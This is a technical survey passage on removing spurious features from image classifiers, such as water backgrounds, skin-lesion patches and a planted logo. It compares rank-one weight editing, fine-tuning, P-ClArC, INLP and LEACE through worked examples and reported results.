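In another invented example, a zebra's shape adds 3 points to both "horse" and "zebra", and its stripes add 4 points to "zebra" and 1 to "horse". The 1 point for "horse" is the fault, which the network learned from photographs of horses beside striped hurdles. "Zebra" scores 7 and "horse" scores 4. Removing stripes from the activations leaves both labels at 3, so the classifier can no longer tell the two animals apart. Changing only the weight that connects stripes to "horse" could lower that label's score to 3 and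 leave "zebra" at 7, which would correct the fault without this side effect. Bareeva and colleagues make the same distinction, and argue that restricting a correction to certain labels is useful no matter how precisely one has isolated the artifact.

A feature can also be spurious in one context and informative in another, even for the same label. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, trained classifiers to recognise toxic comments, with and without 17 words for social groups such as "black" and "gay". Masking the words lowered accuracy from 90.1% to 89.0%. Among the groups they compared, accuracy changed most for comments containing "gay", rising by 19 points on the non-toxic ones and falling by 40 on the toxic ones. Khani and Liang consider part of the overall loss unavoidable, because some comments are toxic when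 they refer to one group but not another, and a classifier can't distinguish these cases without the word. However, some of the lost accuracy had no value, because it came from matching the labels of annotators who had marked comments such as "username is gay" as toxic.

### A feature that really predicts the label

In the previous section, edit A lowered the invented classifier's average accuracy when fewer than about 13% of pictures were conflicting. This drop could occur even if the edit damaged no other behaviour, because water is informative when so few pictures conflict, and the classifier now ignores it.

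*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (Eastwood and colleagues, 2023) quantifies this with synthetic data containing two features. The stable feature agrees with the label 75% of the time in every setting. The unstable feature agrees with it 95% of the time in one training setting, 70% in another and 10% in the test setting. A classifier trained normally relied on the unstable feature and scored 9.9% in the test setting, while one trained to use only the stable feature scored 74.9%.

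For such a classifier, removing the unstable feature raises accuracy wherever that feature agrees with the label less than 75% of the time, and lowers accuracy wherever it agrees more often. Whether to make the edit therefore depends on where people will use the classifier, which nobody can determine from its weights.

But removal is not the best response even in the test setting. A feature that is wrong 90% of the time is as informative as one that is right 90% of the time, provided the classifier reads it the other way round. Eastwood and colleagues show how to find out which way to read it without labels from the new setting. The stable feature supplies provisional labels, and one counts how often these are positive when the unstable feature is. Since the provisional labels contain errors, a formula corrects the count:

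P(label is 1, given the unstable feature) = (P(provisional label is 1, given the unstable feature) + e₀ − 1) / (e₀ + e₁ − 1)

Here e₀ and e₁ are the shares of true 0s and true 1s that receive the correct provisional label. The method draws each provisional label at random, using the probability given by the stable feature. In the synthetic data, this makes both shares 0.625. When the unstable feature is positive, 40% of the provisional labels are positive too, so the formula gives (0.4 + 0.625 − 1)/0.25 = 10%, which is the true share of positive labels. The method scored 89.2%, close to the best possible 90%.

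The proof requires that the stable feature be informative and that the two features vary independently among inputs with the same label. That is plausible for Waterbirds, where the experimenters pasted the birds onto backgrounds, but less so for real photographs, in which gulls favour the sea and ducks favour ponds. The condition may be stricter than necessary, because the method also reached 88.6% on synthetic data that violated it. On PACS, a collection of photos, artworks, cartoons and sketches, adapting to a new kind of picture added only 2.1 to 2.9 points, and on a medical dataset the methods all performed about equally well once tuned. Eastwood and colleagues trained their own classifiers. An edited classifier might supply the provisional labels instead, but they did not test this.

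### Losses that depend on the training data

Khani and Liang note that earlier work attributed accuracy losses to uninformative core features or to removal that corrupts the core features. They add an explanation that requires neither condition and applies when a model has more features than training examples, so that many different sets of weights fit the data perfectly. They assume, as studies of gradient descent suggest, that training finds the set with the smallest sum of squares.

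In their example, the right answer is 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃, where the z's are core features, and the spurious feature is s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃. The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = z₃ = 0, so s is 1 and the answer is 2. A model without s puts a weight of 2 on z₁, so its squared weights sum to 4. A model with s can put a weight of 1 on each of z₁ and s, so its squared weights sum to 2. Writing s in terms of the core features shows how much weight each model effectively gives each core feature. The last row adds a case they do not consider, in which someone deletes s from the finished model.

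| | Weight on z₁ | Weight on z₂ | Weight on z₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Trained without s | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained with s | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Trained with s, then s deleted | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The model with s gives z₂ the correct weight and z₃ a badly wrong one. If the two features vary independently around zero, this model has lower error than the model without s on any group of inputs where the variance of z₂ is more than three times that of z₃. (The paper's prose and the Stanford AI Lab's blog post about it both swap the two features here, but the weights they give lead to the result stated above.) Removing s therefore lowers the error for some groups and raises it for others. Khani and Liang prove that a balanced dataset, in which s and the label are independent, doesn't guarantee that removal will lower the error.

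The last row matters more for editing. Training had split the weight between z₁ and s, so deleting s afterwards halves the prediction, even on the training example. The model trained without s gets that example right. Results from models trained without a feature may therefore understate the harm of deleting it after training, unless the edit also adjusts the remaining weights.

Their CelebA experiment used 1,000 labelled photographs. The network predicted whether the person wears lipstick. The spurious feature, whether the person wears earrings, was a separate yes-or-no input. The table gives the percentage accuracy with and without that input. For the last column, the network that used earrings labelled 50,000 further photographs, and a network without the earrings input trained on these as well as the original 1,000.

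| Group | Share of photographs | With earrings input | Without it | Without it, more photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 52.0 | 85.4 | 82.0 | 83.4 |
| Earrings only | 3.4 | 33.3 | 59.1 | 58.7 |
| Lipstick only | 28.8 | 79.6 | 85.2 | 84.8 |
| Both | 15.8 | 95.0 | 84.1 | 85.2 |
| All | 100 | 83.5 | 82.5 | 83.2 |

Removing the input lowered the average score by one point and raised the worst group's score by 25.8. The score for people wearing both earrings and lipstick fell by 10.9 points. The experiment cannot show how much of this fall comes from the mechanism in the linear example, because earrings were associated with lipstick in the test photographs too and were therefore informative there. The earrings also remained visible in the photographs. The extra photographs recovered 0.7 points of the average loss without restoring the input, which suggests that scarce data caused much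 of that loss.

Removing one spurious feature can also make a network rely more on another. When Khani and Liang removed hair colour from a network that had used both hair colour and earrings, accuracy on people with only earrings fell from 37.0% to 33.3%. This shift happens during training, so an edit that leaves the other weights unchanged would not cause it in the same way. Refitting the network after the edit could.

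### When the two goals do not conflict

A trade-off is not inevitable, because if the class and artifact directions are at right angles, an edit can remove the artifact's influence without weakening the class signal. Setting r to 0 in the earlier illustration would show little, since the score u·a would then not respond to the artifact even before the edit. Suppose instead that u and v are at right angles and the final layer uses both, with the score 0.8(u·a) + 0.6(v·a). With the same class means, noise and artifact as before, this classifier is right on 94.5% of clean pictures and 8.1% of conflicting ones. Removing v completely raises both figures to 97.7%. Accuracy improves on clean pictures too because the noise along v no longer enters the score.

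The finding by Kirichenko and co-workers that Hakemi and colleagues build on gives some reason for optimism, because it suggests that the network already holds the information a corrected classifier needs. But a network can encode birds well in a direction that overlaps with the direction for water, and Bareeva and colleagues report strong correlations between artifact directions and those of other features in trained networks. Even if the directions were orthogonal, removing the feature would still harm zebra classification, and a classifier that ignored the sea would still be less accurate in places with many gulls.

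## Rewriting the weights of one layer

An edit to the bird classifier should change its response to water but not its response to birds. One approach rewrites a single layer's weights so that the activations for water produce the output the layer would give without the water. Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, developed this method for networks that generate pictures. They used it, for example, to make one network draw hats on horses and to stop another from drawing watermarks. Santurkar and colleagues then adapted it to classifiers.

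### A layer as a memory

A simple layer computes v = Wk. Bau and colleagues treat such a layer as a memory that stores the outgoing list v, the *value*, under the incoming list k, the *key*. Image networks have a separate key for each region of a picture. In the generators Bau and colleagues studied, the same key tended to match similar things in different pictures, so changing the value stored under one key could change a whole category of pictures.

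If the keys all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, the layer can store them without interference:

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …

The ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, so k₁ᵀk is a single number that measures how much k overlaps with k₁. Multiplying W by k₁ returns exactly v₁, because k₁ᵀk₁ is 1 and the other overlaps are 0. But real layers handle far more patterns than they have directions at right angles to each other. Bau and colleagues therefore think of W as a compromise that minimizes the total squared error over all the stored pairs.

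### The rank-one edit and its side effects

Suppose an editor wants the layer to output v* for the key k*, with as little extra error as possible for the stored pairs. The best new weights are:

W′ = W + L(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

Here C is the sum of kkᵀ over all the stored keys. Its entries are second-order statistics, which measure how strongly each activation varies and which activations tend to rise together. L is a column of numbers that depends on the desired output. The added term is called *rank-one* because all its rows are multiples of one row, (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ. Computing C requires many pictures, but they don't need labels, and the editor can reuse C for later edits to the same layer.

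The requirement that W′k* equal v* determines L:

L = (v* − Wk*) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

Multiplying W′ by some other key k then gives the side effect on that key:

W′k − Wk = (v* − Wk*) × (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The term in the first bracket is the intended change. The fraction after it, which can be called the *spillover ratio*, is the share of that change that k receives. The ratio equals 1 for k* and can be zero, negative or greater than 1 for other keys. An edit succeeds beyond its own example if the ratio is close to 1 for other keys in the edit scope, and it is local if the ratio is close to 0 for keys outside the scope.

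Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026, *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*) measured this ratio in a language model by editing facts in English and looking at the keys for the same facts in other languages. The ratio peaked at about 0.4 for German and stayed below 0.08 for Hindi and Urdu, so most of the change did not carry over to these languages. Even a high ratio would not have been enough, because every key receives a change in the same direction, v* − Wk*, and another key may need a change in a different direction. This mismatch was the main obstacle in their measurements.

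Locality comes from C⁻¹. Adding up the squared side effects over all the stored keys gives:

total squared side effect = |v* − Wk*|² / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

No other weights that meet the requirement have a smaller total. The denominator is large when k* points in a direction in which few stored keys extend, so editing an unusual pattern has little effect on common ones. But water appears in a large share of the bird pictures, so editing its key will inevitably change the layer's output for many of them.

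By the formula, an edit is more local for stored keys when part of k* lies outside the space they span. That part has no overlap with any stored key, so it increases the denominator without changing the numerator. Any damage from it would affect new inputs that share the unusual part. Yang and colleagues instead argue that the outside part disrupts stored associations, and that correcting a spurious feature avoids this problem because the network saw the feature in training.

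The formula protects only the kinds of pictures used to compute C, and the Waterbirds training set has no plain backdrops. It also gives equal weight to all squared changes in the layer's output, although later layers may discard some of these changes and amplify others. Verma and colleagues describe a stricter variant, AlphaEdit, that limits the weight change to directions in which the stored keys have no component. If C came from the training pictures, this limit would probably prevent the edit from correcting a spurious feature, because the feature's own key would be among those protected.

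Most real layers apply further steps after multiplying by W, such as setting negative numbers to zero. For these layers, Bau and colleagues keep the row (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ fixed and search for L by gradient descent. The side-effect formula then describes only the inputs to those further steps.

### Choosing the key

The choice of k* can determine whether the edit works, as a constructed version of the bird classifier shows. Each key holds two numbers, a and b. The value of a is 1 for water, −1 for land and 0 for a plain backdrop, and b is 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. The layer computes the score 2a + b, and a positive score means "waterbird". In 95% of the training pictures a and b are equal, so the average of a × b is 0.9. C therefore has 1s on its diagonal and 0.9 off it, apart from a scale factor that cancels out.

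One edit uses the key for water without a bird, (1, 0), and sets its score to 0. The spillover ratio is then a − 0.9b, and the new score is 2.8b. Another edit uses the key for a duck on a lake, (1, 1), and sets its score to 1, the score the same duck would get on a plain backdrop. The spillover ratio is then (a + b)/2, and the new score is a.

| Picture | Score before editing | After the edit to water alone | After the edit to the duck on a lake |
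|---|---|---|---|
| Duck on a lake | 3 | 2.8 | 1 |
| Duck in a forest | −1 (wrong) | 2.8 | −1 (wrong) |
| Sparrow over a lake | 1 (wrong) | −2.8 | 1 (wrong) |
| Duck on a plain backdrop | 1 | 2.8 | 0 (undecided) |

The edit to water alone completely removes the classifier's reliance on the background. It also gives the bird more weight, because this is the best remaining way to reproduce the old scores on the training pictures. The duck's score on a plain backdrop rises from 1 to 2.8, which is strictly a failure of locality but a harmless one.

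The edit to the duck on a lake meets its requirement exactly but makes the classifier worse. Its key contains both the duck and the water, so the edit reduces the weights on both by the same amount, and the edited classifier's score depends only on the background. Also requiring the duck on a plain backdrop to keep its score of 1 would solve the problem and change the score to b. This requires a rank-two edit, and Bau and colleagues allow edits to several keys at once.

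A real network has many more activations for telling water from ducks, and an editor can take keys from regions that contain only water. Isolating water may be harder in deep layers, where the activations for one region also reflect its surroundings.

### One exemplar: snow and "iPod"

Santurkar and colleagues define each edit by an *exemplar*, a pair of pictures made up of an original and an altered copy. The key is taken from the altered copy just before the chosen layer, and the value is taken from the original just after it. The edited layer then processes the alteration as if it were not there. The calculation does not use the picture's label.

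One experiment aimed to help an ImageNet classifier recognise vehicles in winter. It replaced the road in one picture of a police van with a snow texture, then edited the last convolutional layer (a layer that applies the same weights to every region) to treat the snow as road. The test pictures were real photographs of seven other things found on roads, such as fire trucks and school buses, with about 20 for most of them. Errors fell across several classes. *Fine-tuning* (training the network further in the ordinary way) on the same example did not help. On the 246 other test pictures containing snow, the edited classifier gave only three fewer correct answers.

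The edit to CLIP is a better test of removing a spurious feature. The exemplar was either a photographed teapot with a handwritten "iPod" note or a picture of a can opener with the word typed onto it. In the original image of each pair, a white patch covered the text. Both versions of the edit corrected every error that the notes had caused on six kinds of household object. Fine-tuning one layer corrected only some of the errors. Fine-tuning all the layers from the edited one to the output corrected many, but the network then associated the word "iPod" with teapots, the class used for fine-tuning, and became less accurate on pictures of real iPods.

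Because a test on six objects is small, Santurkar and colleagues also generated a large one. One program located a concept such as "wheel" in existing pictures, and another gave it a new texture such as wood. With three exemplars from a single class, editing often reduced the errors on *other* classes by more than 20 percentage points. Fine-tuning repaired the class it was trained on but usually caused more errors than it corrected on the others. Fine-tuning on more exemplars, or allowing a larger loss of accuracy elsewhere, often made this worse.

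Santurkar and colleagues made no edit if every setting lowered accuracy by more than 0.25%. They chose the settings using altered pictures from many classes, which someone with a single exemplar would not have. For the snow and "iPod" edits, they reused settings that had worked well in the large test, and they report that tuning on the small test sets would have given similar results.

Santurkar and colleagues tested two variations that help explain why the method works. When they dropped the rank-one restriction and let all the layer's weights change, the edits corrected far fewer errors, both in the edited class and in others. They conclude that the restriction prevents overfitting to the few exemplars. In the second variation, they required the layer's output to match across the whole picture instead of only where they had altered it, and the results improved. They suspect that the unaltered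 regions help preserve the existing associations, much as the extra requirement about the plain backdrop did in the constructed example.

### Editing until a target or a limit

Yang and colleagues apply the same rank-one edit to features that a network has already learned to rely on. They start with a corrupted picture that contains the feature and a cleaned copy that does not. The corrupted picture provides the key and the cleaned copy provides the value. Their procedure repeats four steps:

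1. Score every layer by how much an edit there is likely to help, and pick the highest.
2. Apply the rank-one edit to that layer for a fixed number of steps.
3. Measure the gap that remains between the predictions for the corrupted and cleaned pictures, and the overall accuracy lost so far.
4. Keep the new weights if the loss is within a preset limit, and stop if it is not or if the gap has reached its target.

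In the main tests on spurious features, the target gap was 1 percentage point and the limit was a loss of 7 points, far more than the 0.25% that Santurkar and colleagues allowed. The networks lost much less than 7 points.

In these tests, the spurious feature was a Firefox logo. Yang and colleagues blended it into half the training pictures of one class in CIFAR-10 (a collection of small photographs in ten classes) and into 60% of the pictures of one ImageNet class. For each of the two classes, they then measured accuracy on test pictures without the logo ("clean") and with it. The *excess* is accuracy with the logo minus clean accuracy, so a network that ignored the logo would have an excess of about zero.

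The comparison includes two methods from *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*. P-ClArC subtracts the artifact's direction from the activations, and A-ClArC adds the artifact to other pictures' activations and trains the network further. All figures are percentages or percentage points, and only the "overall" column covers all ten classes.

| Method | Cleaned examples | CIFAR-10 overall | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 excess | ImageNet clean | ImageNet excess |
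|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | – | 94.00 | 94.42 | 5.58 | 81.25 | 10.41 |
| Fine-tuning | 20 | 93.47 | 88.97 | 10.65 | 64.58 | 10.41 |
| P-ClArC | 20 | 88.29 | 16.89 | 0.23 | 8.32 | 2.59 |
| A-ClArC | 20 | 92.41 | 76.77 | 2.57 | 75.66 | 6.59 |
| Rank-one edit, last layer | 1 | 93.19 | 96.65 | 2.23 | 81.25 | 6.25 |
| Rank-one edit, chosen layers | 1 | 92.93 | 94.29 | 1.86 | 81.66 | 4.17 |
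| Rank-one edit, chosen layers | 20 | 93.99 | 94.30 | 0.12 | 81.25 | 2.08 |

With 20 examples, the rank-one edit nearly eliminated the excess on CIFAR-10 and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. P-ClArC reached a similar excess, but only because the network could hardly recognise the class any more, with or without the logo. The likely cause is that only pictures of that class had the logo, so the estimated logo direction also contained much of what distinguishes the class. The damage seems to have been confined to that class. It makes up a tenth of the test pictures, so its 77.5-point fall in accuracy should have lowered overall accuracy by about 7.8 points. Overall accuracy fell by only 5.7 points, so accuracy on the other nine classes must have risen slightly.

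The excess is a weak measure of reliance here. The unedited CIFAR-10 network already classified every picture with the logo correctly, so its excess of 5.58 points was the largest possible with that clean accuracy. On ImageNet, each class has 50 test pictures, so the final excess of 2.08 points is about one picture. More importantly, all the pictures with the logo were aligned. The test did not include, for example, a truck with the logo, which the unedited network might have misclassified.

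Yang and colleagues did test conflicting pictures in a related experiment. They added the logo to 1% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures, all from outside one chosen class, and relabelled them as that class. The resulting network assigned 99.94% of test pictures with the logo to that class. A rank-one edit with 20 cleaned examples reduced this share to 0.26%, while overall accuracy went from 93.67% to 93.61%. P-ClArC reduced the share to 6.21%, with an overall accuracy of 89.97%.

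The correction also worked when the logo was in other positions. One network had learned to respond to the logo in several places. An edit based on one picture with the logo in the bottom-right corner reduced the figure from over 99% to 6.4% in that corner and to between 8.9% and 9.5% in three other places. This is good evidence of edit success beyond the example, although the network had learned the association from false labels and the logo itself stayed the same.

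### Skin lesions and birds

The ISIC experiment is closer to a real correction. Yang and colleagues trained a network to separate benign from malignant skin lesions on data in which coloured patches appeared only next to benign lesions. They made the cleaned copies by hand, covering each patch with skin from elsewhere in the picture. The rank-one edits used ten of these copies.

| Method | Cleaned examples | Overall | Clean | With patches | Excess |
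|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | – | 79.0 | 61.5 | 87.5 | 26.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 10 | 79.5 | 62.0 | 83.0 | 21.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 20 | 80.5 | 53.0 | 64.5 | 11.5 |
| A-ClArC | 20 | 79.5 | 54.5 | 59.5 | 5.0 |
| Rank-one edit, last layer | 10 | 79.5 | 60.0 | 64.5 | 4.5 |
| Rank-one edit, chosen layers | 10 | 80.0 | 61.0 | 62.5 | 1.5 |

Editing chosen layers removed most of the excess and lowered clean accuracy by half a point. The network also became much less accurate on lesions with patches, but this need not mean that the edit damaged it. The network was already poor at recognising benign lesions without a patch, and the edit exposed this weakness. A clinic would care more about melanomas with a patch beside them, but Yang and colleagues did not test these, so their results do not show how many missed cancers the edit would prevent. They also give no ISIC result for P-ClArC.

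Their test on Waterbirds does include conflicting pictures. With ten cleaned examples, editing chosen layers raised worst-group accuracy from 62.90% to 69.18% and left overall accuracy almost unchanged (87.70% before, 87.68% after). Fine-tuning reached a worst-group accuracy of only 63.12%, and their group DRO network reached 63.60%. But group DRO has reached 91.4% elsewhere, so their network is a poor baseline. The improvement from editing was modest, and the edited classifier still got about three in ten pictures in its worst group wrong.

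The results are therefore best for planted logos and weaker for natural features such as water and forests. A logo looks much the same in every picture, while water and forests vary, so their keys probably vary more too. The cleaned copy that the method needs is also easier to get for a planted logo, because the experimenter already has the picture without it. Making ten cleaned copies by hand takes little work when the feature is a plaster, but it is harder to say what a clean version would look like when the feature is lighting or skin colour.

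### Which layer to edit

Santurkar and colleagues found that editing deeper layers worked better, and they usually edited the last convolutional layer. Yang and colleagues edited eight layers of a small network separately and found that the best layer depended on the dataset and the kind of fault. Their procedure therefore scores the layers for each case.

The score uses an attribution method that tracks the network's prediction as the corrupted picture gradually turns into the cleaned one. For each layer, it divides the change in the prediction among that layer's activations. These amounts add up to the same total in every layer, so the layers can be compared. Yang and colleagues combine the amounts with the direction of the rank-one edit, C⁻¹k*, and choose the layer with the largest result. They offer this result as an estimate of how much a small edit to that layer would reduce the gap.

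They checked the score by editing each layer and comparing the results. The score identified the best layer in 80% of cases for two common types of network and in 50% for a third, but they tested only twelve networks, two of them of the third type. Choosing layers also did better than always editing the last one, by 2.3 points of worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 3 points of excess on ISIC. Part of this gain may come from the procedure's ability to edit several layers in turn.

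Work on language models gives a reason for caution. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) examines Causal Tracing, a method for finding where a model stores a fact. The method garbles the subject of a sentence, such as the name of a building, and then restores the original activations in a few neighbouring layers. If the right answer becomes likely again, those activations carried the relevant information. Researchers had used such results to choose which layers to edit.

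Hase and colleagues compared the tracing results for 652 facts with the success of rank-one edits at different layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, the tracing result alone explained 1.6%, and both together explained 94.8%. Edits worked well in layers where tracing had found little sign of the fact, perhaps because a change in one layer can override information from others.

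Tracing had little variation to explain, because edits achieved, on average, more than 96% of the possible improvement at every layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion with other measures, including one for locality, and with other editing methods. When they changed the task to erasing or strengthening a fact, tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points to the variation explained.

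This does not refute Yang and colleagues' score. Causal Tracing shows where information is present, whereas their score estimates the effect of an edit, which is what an editor needs to know. But in the language-model study, a fixed early-to-middle layer worked better than the layer tracing suggested. Yang and colleagues compared their method only with always editing the last layer, so it is unclear whether scoring each case is better than always editing one well-chosen layer.

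Yang, Huang and colleagues, in *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers*, looked for such a layer in vision transformers, another type of image network. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches, and each of its blocks has an attention layer, which exchanges information between patches, and a feed-forward layer, which processes each patch separately. They corrected a twelve-block network's errors on 100 pictures of volleyballs, which it had classified as basketballs, by fine-tuning three neighbouring blocks at a time. Editing the feed-forward layers of blocks 8 to 10 gave the best balance between correcting similar errors and preserving other predictions. Editing attention layers did more damage to other predictions.

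They then trained a second network to select, for each error, which rows or columns of the weight tables in those three layers to change. They tested locality on 2,071 pictures, a demanding set because the unedited network had been nearly undecided between two labels on each. Selecting weights with the second network gave the best trade-off between edit success and locality of the methods they compared. Selecting the same number of weights at random did almost as well until the edit changed less than 1.65% of the network's weights. Above that level, much of the benefit therefore came from changing few weights, regardless of which ones.

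Rank-one editing did poorly in the same comparison. However, Yang, Huang and colleagues applied it to the last feed-forward layer, outside the range that worked best in their own search, so the poor result may be due more to the choice of layer than to the method.

In a small network, an editor may be able to try every layer instead of predicting the best one. Santurkar and colleagues report that one edit takes little more than a minute, so trying all eight layers of such a network would take about ten minutes. However, comparing the results requires held-out pictures for both goals, including conflicting ones, and the editor often lacks these.

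## Removing a feature's direction, always or only when it is present

An editor can also change the activations each time the network runs, without changing the weights. These methods estimate the feature's concept direction and subtract the activations' component along it. As the sticking-plaster example showed, this can also weaken the signal for a class. One remedy is a better projection, and another is to apply the projection only to pictures that seem to contain the feature.

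### Finding the direction

The editor collects pictures with the feature and pictures without it, runs them through the network up to a chosen layer, and records the activations. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, keep only the highest value that each activation reaches anywhere in the picture, so that the feature's position doesn't matter. Finally, the editor computes a direction that leads from the activations without the feature to those with it.

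One way to find a feature's direction is to train a linear probe and use its weights. Pahde and colleagues advise against this, because the weights that best separate pictures with the feature from pictures without it also depend on unrelated variation. Suppose one activation equals the skin's brightness, plus 1 if the picture contains a reflection, and another equals the brightness alone. The best probe subtracts the second from the first. This cancels the brightness and detects every reflection. But a reflection changes only the first activation, so the probe's direction is 45 degrees off. The alternative is a *pattern*, which describes how much each activation changes with the feature. For a yes-or-no feature, the pattern points along the difference between the average activations with and without the feature, which is the correct direction here.

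Bareeva and colleagues checked both options by adding an artifact to pictures and measuring how the activations changed. For the green box in the cartoon-bird pictures, in the ResNet18 network, the pattern had an average cosine of 0.82 with the true change, and the probe's weights had 0.10. These figures come from matched pairs, in which the same picture appears with and without the box. With unmatched pictures from the dataset, they fell to 0.56 and 0.04. For plasters on skin, in the EfficientNet-B0 network, the pattern's cosine was 0.45 with matched pairs and −0.08 without them. An editor who can't add the feature to pictures may therefore remove a direction unrelated to it.

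More examples can help, and a rough direction makes them easier to find. Pahde and colleagues rank unlabelled pictures by how far their activations extend along the direction, have people check the highest-ranked ones, and recompute the direction with the corrected labels.

### Projecting every picture

P-ClArC, the method that did so much damage to one CIFAR-10 class, applies this formula to every picture:

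a′ = a − v(v·a − v·z)

As before, a stands for the activations and v for the concept direction, and z is the average activation of clean pictures. Suppose v is the direction for plasters and z has a value of 2 along it. The edit lowers a picture with a plaster from 7 to 2. It also lowers a clean picture that was at 4 because of some other feature, and raises one that was at 0. Every picture ends up at 2, so the edit also removes any differences between clean pictures along this direction.

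To remove several artifacts at once, P-ClArC removes every combination of their directions, which can greatly reduce accuracy. Bareeva and colleagues trained networks on ten kinds of cartoon bird, with ten background objects that appeared only beside the first kind. Removing all ten objects' directions from a VGG16 network reduced its accuracy on clean pictures from 91.8% to 4.6%, which is worse than guessing.

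### Removing everything a linear readout can find

A network may represent a feature in more than one direction, so removing one direction might leave traces. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP), which trains a linear probe to detect the feature, then removes the probe's direction from all the activations. It repeats this until a new probe can do no better than always guessing the more common answer.

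Ravfogel and colleagues tried this on word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words. At first a linear probe could tell words with male associations from words with female ones without error, but after 35 rounds its accuracy was 49.3%. A small neural network still reached 85.0%, because INLP only protects against *linear readouts*, which are weighted sums of the activations. The final layer of a classifier is a linear readout, so INLP is most useful just before it. If INLP is applied earlier, the layers that follow could recover the feature.

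Kumar and colleagues found that INLP, which repeats the removal, could destroy a classifier that never used the concept. The reflection example shows one reason. The first round subtracts along the probe's direction and leaves each activation equal to the brightness plus half the reflection. A new probe can still partly detect the reflection, so a second round removes what is left, including the brightness.

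*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared 35 rounds of INLP with a single projection along the difference between the averages. The single projection protected about as well against linear readouts and disturbed the similarities between other words less.

*LEACE* (2023) explains why. The paper proves that no linear readout can predict a feature better than a constant guess, as judged by the usual training losses, exactly when the average activations with and without the feature are equal. An edit therefore only has to make the averages equal. Many linear edits do this, and the method called LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the activations least, measured by the mean squared change. For a yes-or-no feature, its formula reduces to:

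a′ = a − d × (w·(a − m)) / (w·d)

Here d is the difference between the two averages, m is the average over all pictures, and w = Σ⁻¹d, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations (their variances and how they vary together). Up to scale, w is the linear probe with the lowest squared error. LEACE therefore uses w to measure how much of the feature a picture contains, and subtracts along d. The other methods use one direction for both. In the reflection example, n is the brightness, and t is 1 if there is a reflection and 0 if not.

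| Method | Measures the feature along | Subtracts along | Activations afterwards, from (n + t, n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (n + t/2, n + t/2) |
| INLP, two rounds | – | – | (0, 0) |
| P-ClArC with a pattern | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (clean average, n) |
| LEACE, if half the pictures have a reflection | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (n + 1/2, n) |

LEACE keeps the brightness in both activations and gives every picture half a reflection. P-ClArC loses the brightness in the first activation, which matters if the final layer uses it there. The two methods subtract the same amount only in special cases. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that plain removal of one direction is equivalent to LEACE when the activations average zero, have equal variance and are uncorrelated.

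The difference was large in language models. *LEACE* reports removing information about parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) from every layer of LLaMA 7B. The model's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text with LEACE, and to 3.24 with a method that also blocks linear readouts but ignores correlations between activations. In a smaller model, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions without fully hiding the parts of speech, while LEACE removed 17.

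Hiding a single plaster feature removes one dimension, and the number of dimensions removed grows with the number of values to hide. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) constructs a case in which the concept is a list of numbers as long as the activation vector. Each number is only weakly related to the activations, yet exact LEACE has to set all the activations to zero.

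### When the feature and the label go together

A small change to the activations can cause a large change in the predictions. Suppose a classifier's final layer takes two activations. The first is 1 for a water background and −1 for a land background. The second is 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The layer adds twice the first activation to the second and predicts "waterbird" if the total is positive. As in Waterbirds, the background matches the type of bird in 95% of the training pictures.

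The network represents water and birds completely separately here, but the imbalance in the data makes the difference between the averages (1, 0.9). LEACE sets the first activation to zero and subtracts 0.9 times its old value from the second. The table shows the percentage accuracy before and after LEACE, and the accuracy when LEACE is fitted to data in which half the pictures are conflicting.

| Pictures | Unedited | LEACE, training data | LEACE, balanced data |
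|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 100.0 | 57.9 | 97.7 |
| Conflicting | 2.3 | 100.0 | 97.7 |
| Plain backdrop | 97.7 | 97.7 | 97.7 |

LEACE reverses the fault when it is fitted to the training data. A duck on a lake scores 0.1 on average, and a duck in a forest scores 1.9. If the layer had 500 more activations, each with a variance of 1 and unrelated to water or birds, the edit would change less than 0.4% of the total variation in the activations, but the accuracies would be the same.

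The damage comes from the requirement itself, not from the choice of distance. *LEACE* proves that the method minimises the mean squared change under every such distance at once, including the change in the final score. In 95% of the training pictures, the bird indicates the background, so a readout that recovers the bird would also predict the water. The edit therefore has to suppress most of the bird signal on those pictures. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) describes a related problem with a least-squares method for erasing concepts. The method's formula includes a term for preserving other concepts, but the edit still damages those that correlate with the erased one.

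Hiding the feature across the whole dataset also doesn't hide it within one class. Among the ducks in the example, the background can still be predicted from the edited score. Something similar may have happened in a test that *LEACE* reports, where a classifier predicted people's professions from short biographies and the feature to remove was gender. The edit lowered accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%, and it reduced the typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier on the edited activations raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap again to 0.158.

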